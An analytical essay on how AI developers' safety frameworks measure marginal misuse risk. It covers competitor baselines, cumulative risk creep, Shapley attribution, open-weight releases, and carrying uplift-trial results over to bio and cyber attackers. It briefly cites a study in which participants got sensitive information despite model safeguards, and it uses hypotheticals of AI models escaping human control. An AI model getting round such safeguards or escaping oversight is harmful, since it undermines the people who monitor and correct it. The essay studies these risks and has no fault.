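A company can use one baseline to decide whether its model is dangerous and another to decide how strong its safeguards should be. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous with respect to biological and chemical weapons, but it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. In October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

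OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for relaxing safeguards: the company must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions may change, because Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still applied the existing framework.

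Other companies' provisions are less specific. Microsoft considers uplift beyond currently available tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's phrase "existing tools" could include other companies' models, although Amazon's researchers gave their control group only public tools such as a search engine. In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed a line that made its safety measures depend partly on what other companies did, but kept a provision for weaker security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining its risk tolerance because that version let the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

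There is a reasonable case for these clauses. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, a company's filters may inconvenience honest users without stopping the attackers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer who keeps to a fixed historical standard could fall behind less careful ones, and might be unable to maintain it without industry-wide rules. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research.

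But a competitor's model makes a company's safeguards pointless only if attackers use it. GovAI points out that they may not know which model is riskiest, or may find it hard to switch. Suppose the competitor's unprotected model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 6%, but only half of attackers know about it. The overall success rate is then 4%. If the company removes the safeguards from an equally helpful model that every attacker knows about, the rate rises to 6%. The company has added 2 percentage points, even though its model is no more dangerous than the competitor's.

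Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths and do better than with either alone. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model, so a second unsafe model adds harm even if it is identical to the first. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be nearly 2%.

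Companies also can't easily check whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker than their own, because they rarely see all of them. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had reached a threshold. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate a competitor's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, and both errors would favour relaxing the company's own safeguards.

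GovAI mainly worries that the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone. European transport regulators use relative risk differently, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer offers some protection, but a company could keep that promise while being only slightly more careful than the least careful developer.

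Anthropic had a similar clause until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. If it judges the industry's absolute risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must publish an analysis of their capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it.

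Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This is an improvement because readers can then see the total risk as well as the increase. The policy also requires Anthropic to be more careful in some cases because of its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing highly capable AI, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures.

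### Five releases that each look small

Suppose success starts at 2%, and each of five releases multiplies it by 1.25.

| Release | Success rate | Difference from previous release | Ratio to previous release | Difference from the start | Ratio to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.25 | 0.5 points | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 0.6 points | 1.25 | 1.1 points | 1.56 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.8 points | 1.25 | 1.9 points | 1.95 |
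| 4 | 4.9% | 1.0 points | 1.25 | 2.9 points | 2.44 |
| 5 | 6.1% | 1.2 points | 1.25 | 4.1 points | 3.05 |

Each release's increase in the success rate looks modest compared with the release before, but together the releases more than triple the rate. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

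Let s0 be the success rate at the start, s1 the rate after the first release and s2 the rate after the second. Then

(s1 − s0) + (s2 − s1) = s2 − s0

(s1 / s0) × (s2 / s1) = s2 / s0.

Successive differences in risk add up to the total difference, and successive ratios multiply to give the total ratio, because the intermediate risks cancel. Developers can therefore use either measure to show the cumulative effect if they report it against the same starting point.

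Combining attributable fractions requires multiplying the shares that remain when each fraction is subtracted from 1. Each of the five releases has a fraction of 0.20, and five factors of 0.80 multiply to about 0.33, so the fraction for the whole series is about 0.67. Adding the fractions would give 1.00, which would mean that nobody could succeed without AI. Causal power combines in a similar way, except that the shares to multiply are the shares of failures that remain after each release.

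The choice of measure affects whether the rise ever triggers a rule with a moving baseline. If the rule requires stronger safeguards when a release doubles the success rate of the previous one, these releases never trigger it, whereas the fourth release would if the baseline stayed at the original 2%. A rule based on a gain of 2 percentage points over the previous release would eventually be triggered, because each 25% increase adds more points as the success rate rises, but only at the eighth release, when success reached about 12%.

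If each release added the same number of percentage points instead, the ratios would shrink with each release. Five gains of 0.8 points would take success from 2% to 6%. The ratio would be 1.40 for the first release and 1.15 for the last, although both enabled the same number of extra attacks. A ratio to the latest model therefore makes later releases look less harmful than earlier ones that added the same risk.

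A developer can also split a large increase into smaller ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and notes that many developers can take small steps at the same time. If ten companies each raised the risk by 1% in a month, the total would rise by about 10%. The post suggests that limiting the rate of increase would make more sense than limiting each step, though even a slow increase becomes large if it continues long enough.

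All five releases could come from one company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own AI systems or only its competitors'. If it includes the company's own, each release raises the baseline for the next, so risk the company created can make its later models look safer. Including systems that competitors are only expected to release is riskier still, because each company could then act recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

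Small steps are also very hard to measure. By a standard approximate calculation, a trial would need about 13,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, from 2% to 2.5%, but only about 360 in each group to detect the whole rise, from 2% to 6.1%. Five ordinary-sized trials, each comparing a new model with the previous one, could easily all find "no significant uplift" while the success rate tripled. A fixed baseline makes a dangerous cumulative effect easier to detect, so it is useful even to a developer who cares mainly about the latest release.

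A fixed baseline has its own weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum points out that real threats change over time, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. The fifth developer could also fairly object to being blamed for the entire rise of 4.1 points when its own release added only 1.2. The simplest solution is to report success rates for both comparisons, using the same task and the same kind of participants. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

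### When either of two models would have been enough

The separate effects of a series of releases add up to the total effect, unless two models can do the same job. For example, models A and B might each raise success from 2% to 6% on their own, while having both also raises it only to 6%.

| Models available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A only | 6% |
| B only | 6% |
| Both | 6% |

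If both are available, removing only A or only B has no marginal effect, but removing both would lower the success rate by 4 percentage points. Philosophers call an outcome like this *overdetermined*, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed.

One response is to judge the models as a group and say that A and B together add 4 points. This is the right figure for a government that can regulate both developers, because it measures what the government could achieve. But neither developer can work out from it how much of the 4 points to count as its own.

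Another response is to divide the effect using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. We imagine adding the models one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each adds. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 4 points and the other adds 0, so each model's average is (4 + 0)/2, or 2 points.

The Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and models that make identical contributions get equal shares. Comparing each release with the best model already available is equivalent to using only the historical order, which gives the first developer all 4 points and the second none. The Shapley method can also divide a ratio if we average the logarithms. The joint ratio of 3 becomes two factors of √3, or about 1.73 each.

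A share of 2 points can be a fair way to divide the cost of monitoring or compensation, but it doesn't predict what will happen if one developer acts. If only A's developer withdraws its model, the success rate doesn't change. The shares also depend on how many models are counted. With ten interchangeable models, each gets 0.4 points, which could fall below any limit set for a single model. If A's developer releases two equivalent versions that are counted separately, its combined share rises from 2 points to about 2.7, and B's falls to about 1.3. For models that aren't interchangeable, researchers would need a success rate for every combination, or 32 rates for five models.

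The remaining option is to accept that each model's effect is zero. This is correct for a developer deciding alone if the other model will stay available regardless, but it is a poor basis for an industry's decisions. If A's developer adds effective safeguards first, the success rate stays at 6% until B's developer does the same, and then falls to 2%. The whole reduction seems to come from B's safeguards, although it required both developers to act. If each developer waits because its own safeguards would make no difference, the success rate stays at 6%.

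A reply to *marginal risk is bs* shows how quickly marginal effects can shrink with each additional developer. Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone, and the first one built has a 90% chance of doing so. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4%, and a third to about 89.3%, an increase of only 2.9 percentage points. Since the three are identical, each could claim to be the third, and their claimed contributions would add up to less than 9 points of the 89.3% risk. The Shapley value would assign each of them nearly 30 points.

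If developers could realistically act together, through regulation or an agreement, a release decision should give the most weight to the joint effect of their models. The estimate that one model adds zero risk when another is available is relevant only if the developers can't act together. Before relying on that estimate, a developer should have to show that the other model will remain available and that attackers will use it.

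### Releases that cannot be undone

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Users can run the model on their own computers, modify it and often remove its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block users, improve the filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it but can't delete the copies that people already have.

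*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and with proprietary models, but adds that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm the model could cause later.

Suppose model A runs only on its developer's servers and has weak safeguards, so it raises attackers' success rate from 2% to 6%. Another developer then releases model B with open weights, and B gives the same help, so a careful comparison at release finds a marginal effect of zero. A year later, A's developer fixes its safeguards completely. Without B, the success rate would return to 2%, but it stays at 6% because B is still available. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, B is now responsible for 40 extra successes every year.

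If a third developer would have released an equally helpful open-weight model two years after A's fix, whether or not B existed, then B caused only the extra harm in those two years, or 80 successes. But B's developer can't be sure that anyone else would have released such a model. Several developers might each release one partly because they assume another will, and so make the assumption true.

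The framework bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed them. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but equally capable models can help attackers by different amounts. Suppose a closed model would raise attackers' success rate to 6% without its filters, but only to 3% with them. An equally capable open-weight model, with safeguards that users can remove, would raise the rate to 6%, adding 3 percentage points over the closed model.

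The help an open-weight model provides can also grow after release, as people retrain it or connect it to better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test again after material changes, such as to training methods or tool use. Developers can use new tests to warn defenders about a model that is already public, but they can't recall it, so the assessment before release should allow for improvements that users are likely to make.

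Open-weight models are a more dependable baseline for later decisions than models on a company's servers, because they stay available. A thief gains little by stealing the weights of a model that is no better than one anybody can download. According to GovAI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies take open models into account when deciding how well to protect their own from theft. But the comparison justifies weaker security only if the company's model is no more useful to attackers than the open one.

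A developer who is unsure about an open-weight release can release the model later, but can't reverse a release that turns out to be harmful. That is a reason to calculate the model's uplift twice, once with today's closed models in the baseline and once without them. If the model looks safe only when the baseline includes a competitor's poorly protected service, its safety depends on that competitor never strengthening its safeguards.

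## Does an effect measured in a trial carry over to real attackers?

Volunteers in an uplift trial and real attackers can succeed at very different rates even if they have the same tools. The volunteers have a clear goal and no reason to fear the police, and most trials cover only part of an attack. Real attackers may be more determined, and either more or less skilled. Their success rate without the model, p0, is usually unknown, so an analyst has to guess it and then assume that some measure of the effect, such as the difference or the ratio, is the same for them as in the trial.

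In a hypothetical trial, a model raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. The table shows what this result implies for attackers who succeed 1% of the time without the model, and for two other baselines.

| What stays the same | Value in the trial | Formula for p1 | p0 = 0.01% | p0 = 1% | p0 = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (RD) | 30 points | p0 + RD | 30% | 31% | 90% |
| Risk ratio (RR) | 2.5 | p0 × RR | 0.025% | 2.5% | 150% (impossible) |
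| Odds ratio (OR) | 4 | p0 × OR / (1 − p0 + p0 × OR) | 0.04% | 3.9% | 86% |
| Causal power (CP) | 0.375 | p0 + (1 − p0) × CP | 37.5% | 38% | 75% |

All four assumptions fit the trial perfectly, so recruiting more volunteers of the same kind wouldn't show which one is right. Of 1,000 attackers with a p0 of 1%, 10 would succeed without the model. With the model, 25 would succeed if the ratio is the same as in the trial, and about 381 if causal power is the same.

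The four predictions would still differ with a better estimate of p0. Lowering p0 from 1% to 0.01% hardly changes the predictions based on the difference and causal power, but it cuts those based on the ratio and odds ratio about a hundredfold. If p0 were zero, a constant ratio or odds ratio would imply that nobody succeeds with the model either, while a constant difference or causal power would imply that about a third do. Choosing a measure therefore means taking a view on whether the model can help people who would otherwise have no chance.

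### What medical researchers assume

Doctors have the same problem when a patient's risk differs from that of the people in a trial. They often multiply the patient's risk by the trial's risk ratio, and some evidence supports this. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood pressure drugs, which cut the five-year risk of stroke to about 0.6 times its baseline. The ratio was the same whether the baseline was 1.5% or 20%, although the risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second.

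Not every drug follows this pattern. *Clinical dichotomania* (2023) examines a trial of irbesartan for preventing kidney disease, in which neither the risk ratio nor the odds ratio was constant across patients with different baseline risks. It recommends treating the assumption that either ratio is constant as provisional.

*Causal analysis of absolute and relative risk reductions* (Meder, Wu and Rebitschek, 2025) connects this choice to theories of causal strength. In the Pfizer vaccine trial, 0.88% of people given a placebo developed Covid-19, compared with 0.04% of those vaccinated, an absolute reduction of 0.84 percentage points and a relative reduction of 95%. Among 1,000 health workers with a baseline risk of 10%, the same absolute reduction would leave about 92 cases after vaccination, while the same relative reduction would leave 5. Where the virus has disappeared, a constant absolute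 reduction implies a negative number of cases.

The relative reduction works well here because a vaccine plausibly blocks a fixed share of the infections that would otherwise occur. Meder and colleagues show that the relative reduction equals Cheng's measure of preventive power, while the absolute reduction is the risk difference with its sign reversed. They conclude that no measure inherently carries over to new populations, and that whether one does depends on how the cause works. The match with Cheng's measure holds only for prevention. When an AI model raises the chance of success, the relative increase is the risk ratio minus 1, which isn't causal power.

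### The switch relative risk

In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed measuring treatments that lower a risk with the ordinary risk ratio, which compares the proportions of people who have the outcome. For treatments that raise a risk, she proposed the *survival ratio*, (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which compares the proportions who don't. Statisticians later combined the two into one measure, the *switch relative risk*.

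In *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues defend this rule with a model in which hidden "switches" determine how people respond to a treatment. For example, people with a certain gene might have a severe allergic reaction whenever they take penicillin. If the gene is equally common in two populations and unrelated to other causes of such reactions, the survival ratio is the same in both, even if reactions without penicillin are more common in one of them.

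The risk ratio would be stable only if the gene made *avoiding* penicillin enough to prevent every severe reaction, including reactions to other things. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

The choice can change a medical decision. A study in Israel found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with a high baseline risk of 1%, assuming a constant ratio gives a risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while assuming a constant survival ratio gives 1.0027%. The constant ratio gives the larger figure here because the patient's baseline is higher than the study's, but it gives the smaller figure in the invented trial because the attackers' baseline is lower than the volunteers'.

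The survival ratio equals 1 minus causal power, so applying Sheps's rule to a helpful model keeps causal power constant and implies that 38% of the attackers succeed. But the argument assumes monotonicity, and that one type of switch explains nearly all of the effect. *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) acknowledges that any reasonable epidemiologist would be wary of the second assumption. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite convincing data that risk ratios are stable when treatments reduce risk, but say that researchers still need to test the survival ratio for treatments that increase risk.

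### Adjusting for a different mix of people

Analysts can sometimes measure the effect in subgroups instead of choosing one constant for everybody. In the earlier invented trial, where half the participants had technical training, the model added 8 percentage points among trained people and 20 among untrained people, for an average of 14. If only a tenth of attackers are trained, the average becomes 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8 points.

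This calculation doesn't require the attackers' p0. Colnet and colleagues show that an analyst applying a risk difference to a new population only has to adjust for traits that change the size of the difference and whose frequency differs between the trial and that population. For most other measures, the analyst generally has to adjust for every trait that predicts success and differs in frequency. However, the trial must have included people like the attackers, and each subgroup's risk difference must be the same outside the trial.

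The second condition can fail even when the cause works identically on everyone. Colnet and colleagues use the example of Russian roulette, which kills a player with probability 1/6. In a healthy group, playing raises the death rate by nearly 17 percentage points. In a group where 60% would soon have died anyway, it raises the rate by only about 7 points, because it can add deaths only among the other 40%. In both groups, playing multiplies the survival rate by 5/6.

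### Why the odds ratio depends on who is in the trial

When applied to a new group, an odds ratio never predicts a probability above 100%, but a risk ratio can. The invented trial's risk ratio of 2.5 would do so for any group with a p0 above 40%. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining the results of trials, cites an argument by Doi and colleagues that this makes the odds ratio more portable than the risk ratio. But when the model helps, causal power never predicts a probability above 100% either, so the argument doesn't favour the odds ratio over causal power.

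If a model adds the same amount to everyone's skill, measured as the logarithm of the odds of success, then its odds ratio is the same for everyone. That is a reasonable first guess about AI help. But even if it holds for every person, the odds ratio for the whole trial will usually differ from the odds ratio for each person.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented population of men and women, reworked here so that the outcome becomes more common.

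| Group | Number in each arm | Outcome without and with treatment | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 20%, 60% | 40 points | 6.0 |
| Men | 1,000 | 0.6%, 3.5% | 2.9 points | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 2.4%, 8.6% | 6.3 points | 3.9 |

The treatment multiplies the odds by about 6 in both groups but by only 3.9 overall. Both arms contain the same mix of people, so neither chance nor an unfair comparison explains the lower overall figure. The odds ratio is *non-collapsible*, meaning that its overall value need not be a weighted average of the subgroup values. The overall risk difference, by contrast, is the average of 40 and 2.9 points, weighted by group size.

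An analyst who applied the overall odds ratio of 3.9 to the men alone would predict a rise from 0.6% to 2.3%, but the true figure is 3.5%. Two trials of the same model could also report different odds ratios only because one recruited a more varied group.

Huitfeldt and colleagues prove that two populations matched on everything that determines how people respond to a treatment will still have different odds ratios unless the treatment has no effect or the matching also makes their success rates equal.

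### Which mechanism fits AI help?

The kind of switch that Huitfeldt and colleagues find implausible for penicillin is quite natural for an attack. Any one of many causes is enough to produce anaphylaxis, whereas an attack requires many steps and fails if any one of them fails. Someone who can't get past a difficult design step without the model will therefore fail, however good they are at everything else.

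Suppose that in the invented trial, 40% of people without the model got past an obstacle and half of those completed the remaining steps, so 20% succeeded. With the model, everyone got past the obstacle, but the model didn't help with the remaining steps, so 50% succeeded. Two groups of attackers might both have a p0 of 1%, but for different reasons.

| Group | Get past the obstacle without the model | Complete the remaining steps | p0 | p1 |
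|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Attackers with harder remaining steps | 40% | 2.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Attackers with a harder obstacle | 2% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

The ratio carries over to the first group of attackers, because the model removes the same obstacle and the remaining steps are just harder. For the second group, none of the four constants carries over, and the true success rate is higher than any of them predicts. The analyst needs to know *why* p0 is low, and trial results on separate steps are much more useful for this than one overall success rate.

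When an AI agent can carry out a whole cyber attack by itself, its chance of success may hardly depend on the user's skill, so its causal power should be roughly constant across users. RAND's later tests, in which a coding agent solved every hacking challenge without expert prompts, are consistent with this. As models move from giving advice to doing the work themselves, a ratio from an older trial will probably underestimate how much they help people who have little chance of succeeding alone.

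It is harder to think of a mechanism that would keep the difference constant. If the model never makes anyone fail, a constant difference means that the same share of every population succeeds only because of the model, however many could succeed without it. That might be roughly true of two similar groups, but it is a poor assumption when p0 falls from 20% to 1%.

All these predictions also assume that attackers get the same help from the model as volunteers do. Safeguards could reduce that help, but perhaps not by much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

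### Attacks with several steps

A model may help with many steps of an attack. If an attack has five independent steps and the model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from 3.1% (0.5⁵) to 16.8% (0.7⁵).

| Steps | Success without the model | Success with the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 1.4 |
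| 3 | 12.5% | 34.3% | 21.8 points | 2.7 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.8% | 13.7 points | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7 points | 29 |

The 1.4-fold gain per step becomes a 5.4-fold gain over five steps. An analyst who measured one step and applied its ratio to the whole attack would predict a success rate of only 4.4%. That prediction would be correct if the model helped with just one of the five steps.

If attackers must also complete a sixth step, and succeed at it 10% of the time with or without the model, the model raises overall success from 0.31% to 1.7%. The ratio is still 5.4, but the difference falls from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Even if the model made success at the first five steps certain, overall success would be only 10%, although the ratio would be 32. Someone who wants to know how many extra attacks will succeed therefore has to study the steps that the model doesn't improve.

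In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use chains like this to model nine kinds of cyber attack. To save work, they don't ask experts how AI would change any probability that is already at least 85%, because it has little room to rise. Raising a step's probability from 85% to 100% would multiply the overall probability of success by at most 1.18.

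Their models also allow for alternative techniques. The effect of improving those techniques then depends on how many the attacker can try and how many must work. If two independent techniques each improve from a 50% to a 70% chance of success, and the attacker can try both but needs only one to work, success at that step rises from 75% to 91%, a ratio of 1.2. If both have to work, success rises from 25% to 49%, a ratio of about 2. If the attacker has time to try only one, success rises from 50% to 70%, a ratio of 1.4.

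### When the steps are not independent

People who succeed at one step are often better than average at the next, so multiplying the average success rates can give the wrong answer. In the next example, half the attackers are skilled. The steps are independent among the skilled and among the unskilled, and the average success rate at each step is still 50% without the model and 70% with it.

| Group | Each step, without and with the model | All five steps, without and with the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
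|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90%, 95% | 59%, 77% | 18 points | 1.3 |
| Unskilled | 10%, 45% | 0.001%, 1.8% | 1.8 points | about 1,800 |
| Everyone | 50%, 70% | 30%, 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The overall success rate now rises from 30% to 40%, instead of from 3.1% to 16.8%. The ratio is 1.3 instead of 5.4, because most successes come from skilled people who didn't need much help. The Active Site trial showed the same kind of dependence, since more people completed the core sequence than you would expect from the success rates on its separate tasks.

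The remedy is to measure each step only among people who completed the previous ones. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for these conditional probabilities, which one can multiply even when the steps are related. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task gives observed rates. Of the people with models, 78% requested materials, 55% of those used the right ones, 88% of those also had a workable method, and 41% of those finished. Multiplying the four rates gives the overall success rate of 16%.

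These rates suggest where better help would matter most. If success rates at the later steps stayed the same, perfecting the choice of materials would multiply overall success by 1.8, while perfecting the choice of method would multiply it by only 1.1. But the later rates might fall, because weaker people who got past an early step with the model's help may fail the later steps more often than people who got there without it.

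### Novices and experts

The example with two skill levels shows that the group that learns most from a model may not be the group it makes most dangerous. At each step, the model raises the chance of success by 35 percentage points for unskilled people and only 5 for skilled people. Over the whole attack, it adds 1.8 points for the unskilled and 18 for the skilled, who were already close to succeeding. The ratio of the chance of success with the model to the chance without it is still higher for the unskilled.

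The total number of extra successes depends on how many novices and how many skilled people make an attempt. With these figures, novices would account for more of the extra successes only if they made over ten times as many attempts as skilled people. That is possible, since far more people lack scientific training than have it.

Trials have not settled whether AI helps experts or novices more. Hong and colleagues note that experts can ask more precise questions, recognise wrong answers and fit good suggestions into their work. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 gave some evidence of this, with larger gains for experts than for students, but in RAND's cyber trial novices gained more. In the nine attack models that Murray and colleagues built, AI did not consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, although these results rest on estimates by experts and language models, not on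 trials.

Novices also improve with practice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that people can learn manual laboratory techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a protocol reliably in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills. If so, an attacker who practises for six months may differ greatly in skill from the volunteers in a novice trial. Researchers could study this by retesting some participants after training.

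All five worrying biology cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 also involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. This is a good reason not to rely only on trials with novices. It doesn't show that scientists are the main threat, because a company may notice a scientist's advanced questions more easily than a novice's vague ones.

Testing experts could also give an earlier warning. An expert may lack only one piece of knowledge, and a model could become able to supply it well before it could guide a novice through the whole process. A developer who waits for novices to succeed in a trial could miss the period when the model helps only experts.

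Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. A small trial can't easily compare a virologist with twenty years' experience to a recent graduate. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving each expert two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, and randomising both the order of the tasks and which one comes with the model. The tasks also need to be hard enough that most experts fail without the model, so that the model can improve their results.

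## How can uplift be compared between biology, cyber attacks and other domains?

To compare uplift between domains, an analyst has to estimate expected harm. Suppose a model makes a pandemic attack five times as likely to succeed and online fraud 1.05 times as likely. These ratios don't show which increase does more harm, because the two crimes differ in how often people attempt them, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. A gain in percentage points has the same problem. Amazon's study, for example, required the same minimum gain of 10 points in all four of its domains, regardless of how much harm a successful attack in each would do.

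### Attempts, success and damage

Let N be the number of attempts in a year, p the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the average damage per success. Expected harm is N × p × D. If 0 marks the values without the model and 1 the values with it, then

added expected harm = N1·p1·D1 − N0·p0·D0.

We can split this into three parts:

N0·(p1 − p0)·D0 + (N1 − N0)·p1·D0 + N1·p1·(D1 − D0).

The first part is the extra harm from attempts that would have happened anyway and now succeed more often. The second comes from additional attempts, and the third from larger attacks. An uplift trial provides evidence only about p1 − p0, because the researchers decide how many people take part and give them all the same task.

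In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. The model raises all three numbers by half, to 150 attempts, 15% and $1.5 million, and expected harm rises to $33.75 million. Of the added $23.75 million, $5 million comes from higher success among the original 100 attempts, $7.5 million from extra attempts and $11.25 million from larger attacks. An analyst who had only a trial's measure of the change in success rate, and used the old values for the number of attempts and the harm per success, would find about a fifth of the added harm.

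*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses this narrower calculation. It multiplies the change in the probability of success by the damage per success and the number of attempts, which it assumes stays fixed. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) instead lets all three factors vary in its model of terrorism, and raises the question of whether AI help with planning would mainly enable more people to try or make attempts more successful.

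If someone attacks only because the model exists, all of p1 counts as added risk, because they would not have tried without it. New attackers can also make the model look harmless in crime statistics by lowering the overall success rate. Suppose 100 skilled attackers succeed 10% of the time without the model and 20% with it, and the model brings in 300 novices who succeed 5% of the time. Successful attacks rise from 10 to 35, but the success rate falls from 10% to 8.75%.

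The success rate can also fall because attackers choose harder targets. A gang with a 20% chance of stealing $100,000 from a small firm does $20,000 of expected damage per attempt. If the model lets the gang try large firms instead, with a 5% chance of stealing $10 million, the expected damage rises to $500,000.

### Online fraud and a pandemic attack

In the next invented example, N and D stay fixed. There are a million attempts at online fraud each year, and the model raises their success rate from 1.00% to 1.05%. There are two attempts a year to start a pandemic, and the model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A successful fraud costs $10,000, and a successful pandemic attack kills a million people.

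| Measure | Online fraud | Pandemic attack | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.05 points | 0.4 points | Pandemic |
| Risk ratio | 1.05 | 5 | Pandemic |
| Odds ratio | 1.05 | 5.02 | Pandemic |
| Attributable fraction | 0.05 | 0.80 | Pandemic |
| Causal power | 0.0005 | 0.004 | Pandemic |
| Extra successes per year | 500 | 0.008 | Fraud |
| Added expected harm per year | $5 million | 8,000 deaths | Depends on the value of a life |

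All the measures based on p0 and p1 rank the pandemic attack first, but they would do so regardless of how many people it killed. If each success in the second column were another $10,000 fraud, the ratio would still be 5 and the added harm would be $80 a year. Counting extra successes ranks fraud first because it gives a $10,000 theft the same weight as a million deaths.

The risk difference also ranks the two correctly only by luck. If the pandemic attack's success rate rose from 0.001% to 0.005% instead, the difference would be 0.004 percentage points, well below the 0.05 points for fraud. The model would still add 80 expected deaths a year, which most people would consider worse than $5 million of fraud.

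In the original example, fraud would come first only if we valued a life at less than $625 ($5 million divided by 8,000 deaths). No serious analyst would use so low a value, so people who disagree about the value of a life can still agree on the ranking. The value matters when the totals are closer, and published work on AI risk implies several different values. If the two limits in California's SB 53 (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage) were equally bad, each death or serious injury would be worth $20 million. The forecasting surveys described below include questions about outbreaks that cause 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which implies $10 million per death. These limits may not have been meant as exchange rates, but an analyst who converts deaths into dollars has to choose a rate.

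The analyst also has to decide what counts as damage and how to weigh it, which no trial can settle. Money taken by a fraudster is a loss to the victim but only partly a loss to the world, and $10,000 means more to a pensioner than to a bank. Some people would pay more to avoid a small chance of a million deaths than the same expected number of deaths spread over many accidents.

### What experts expect about epidemics

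The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts to estimate the change in risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

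That is a difference of 1.2 percentage points, a ratio of 5 and an attributable fraction of 0.80 (new calculation). The underlying probabilities are per year, not per attempt, so they already combine the number of attempts with the chance that each succeeds. The fivefold increase could come from more attackers, more capable ones or both.

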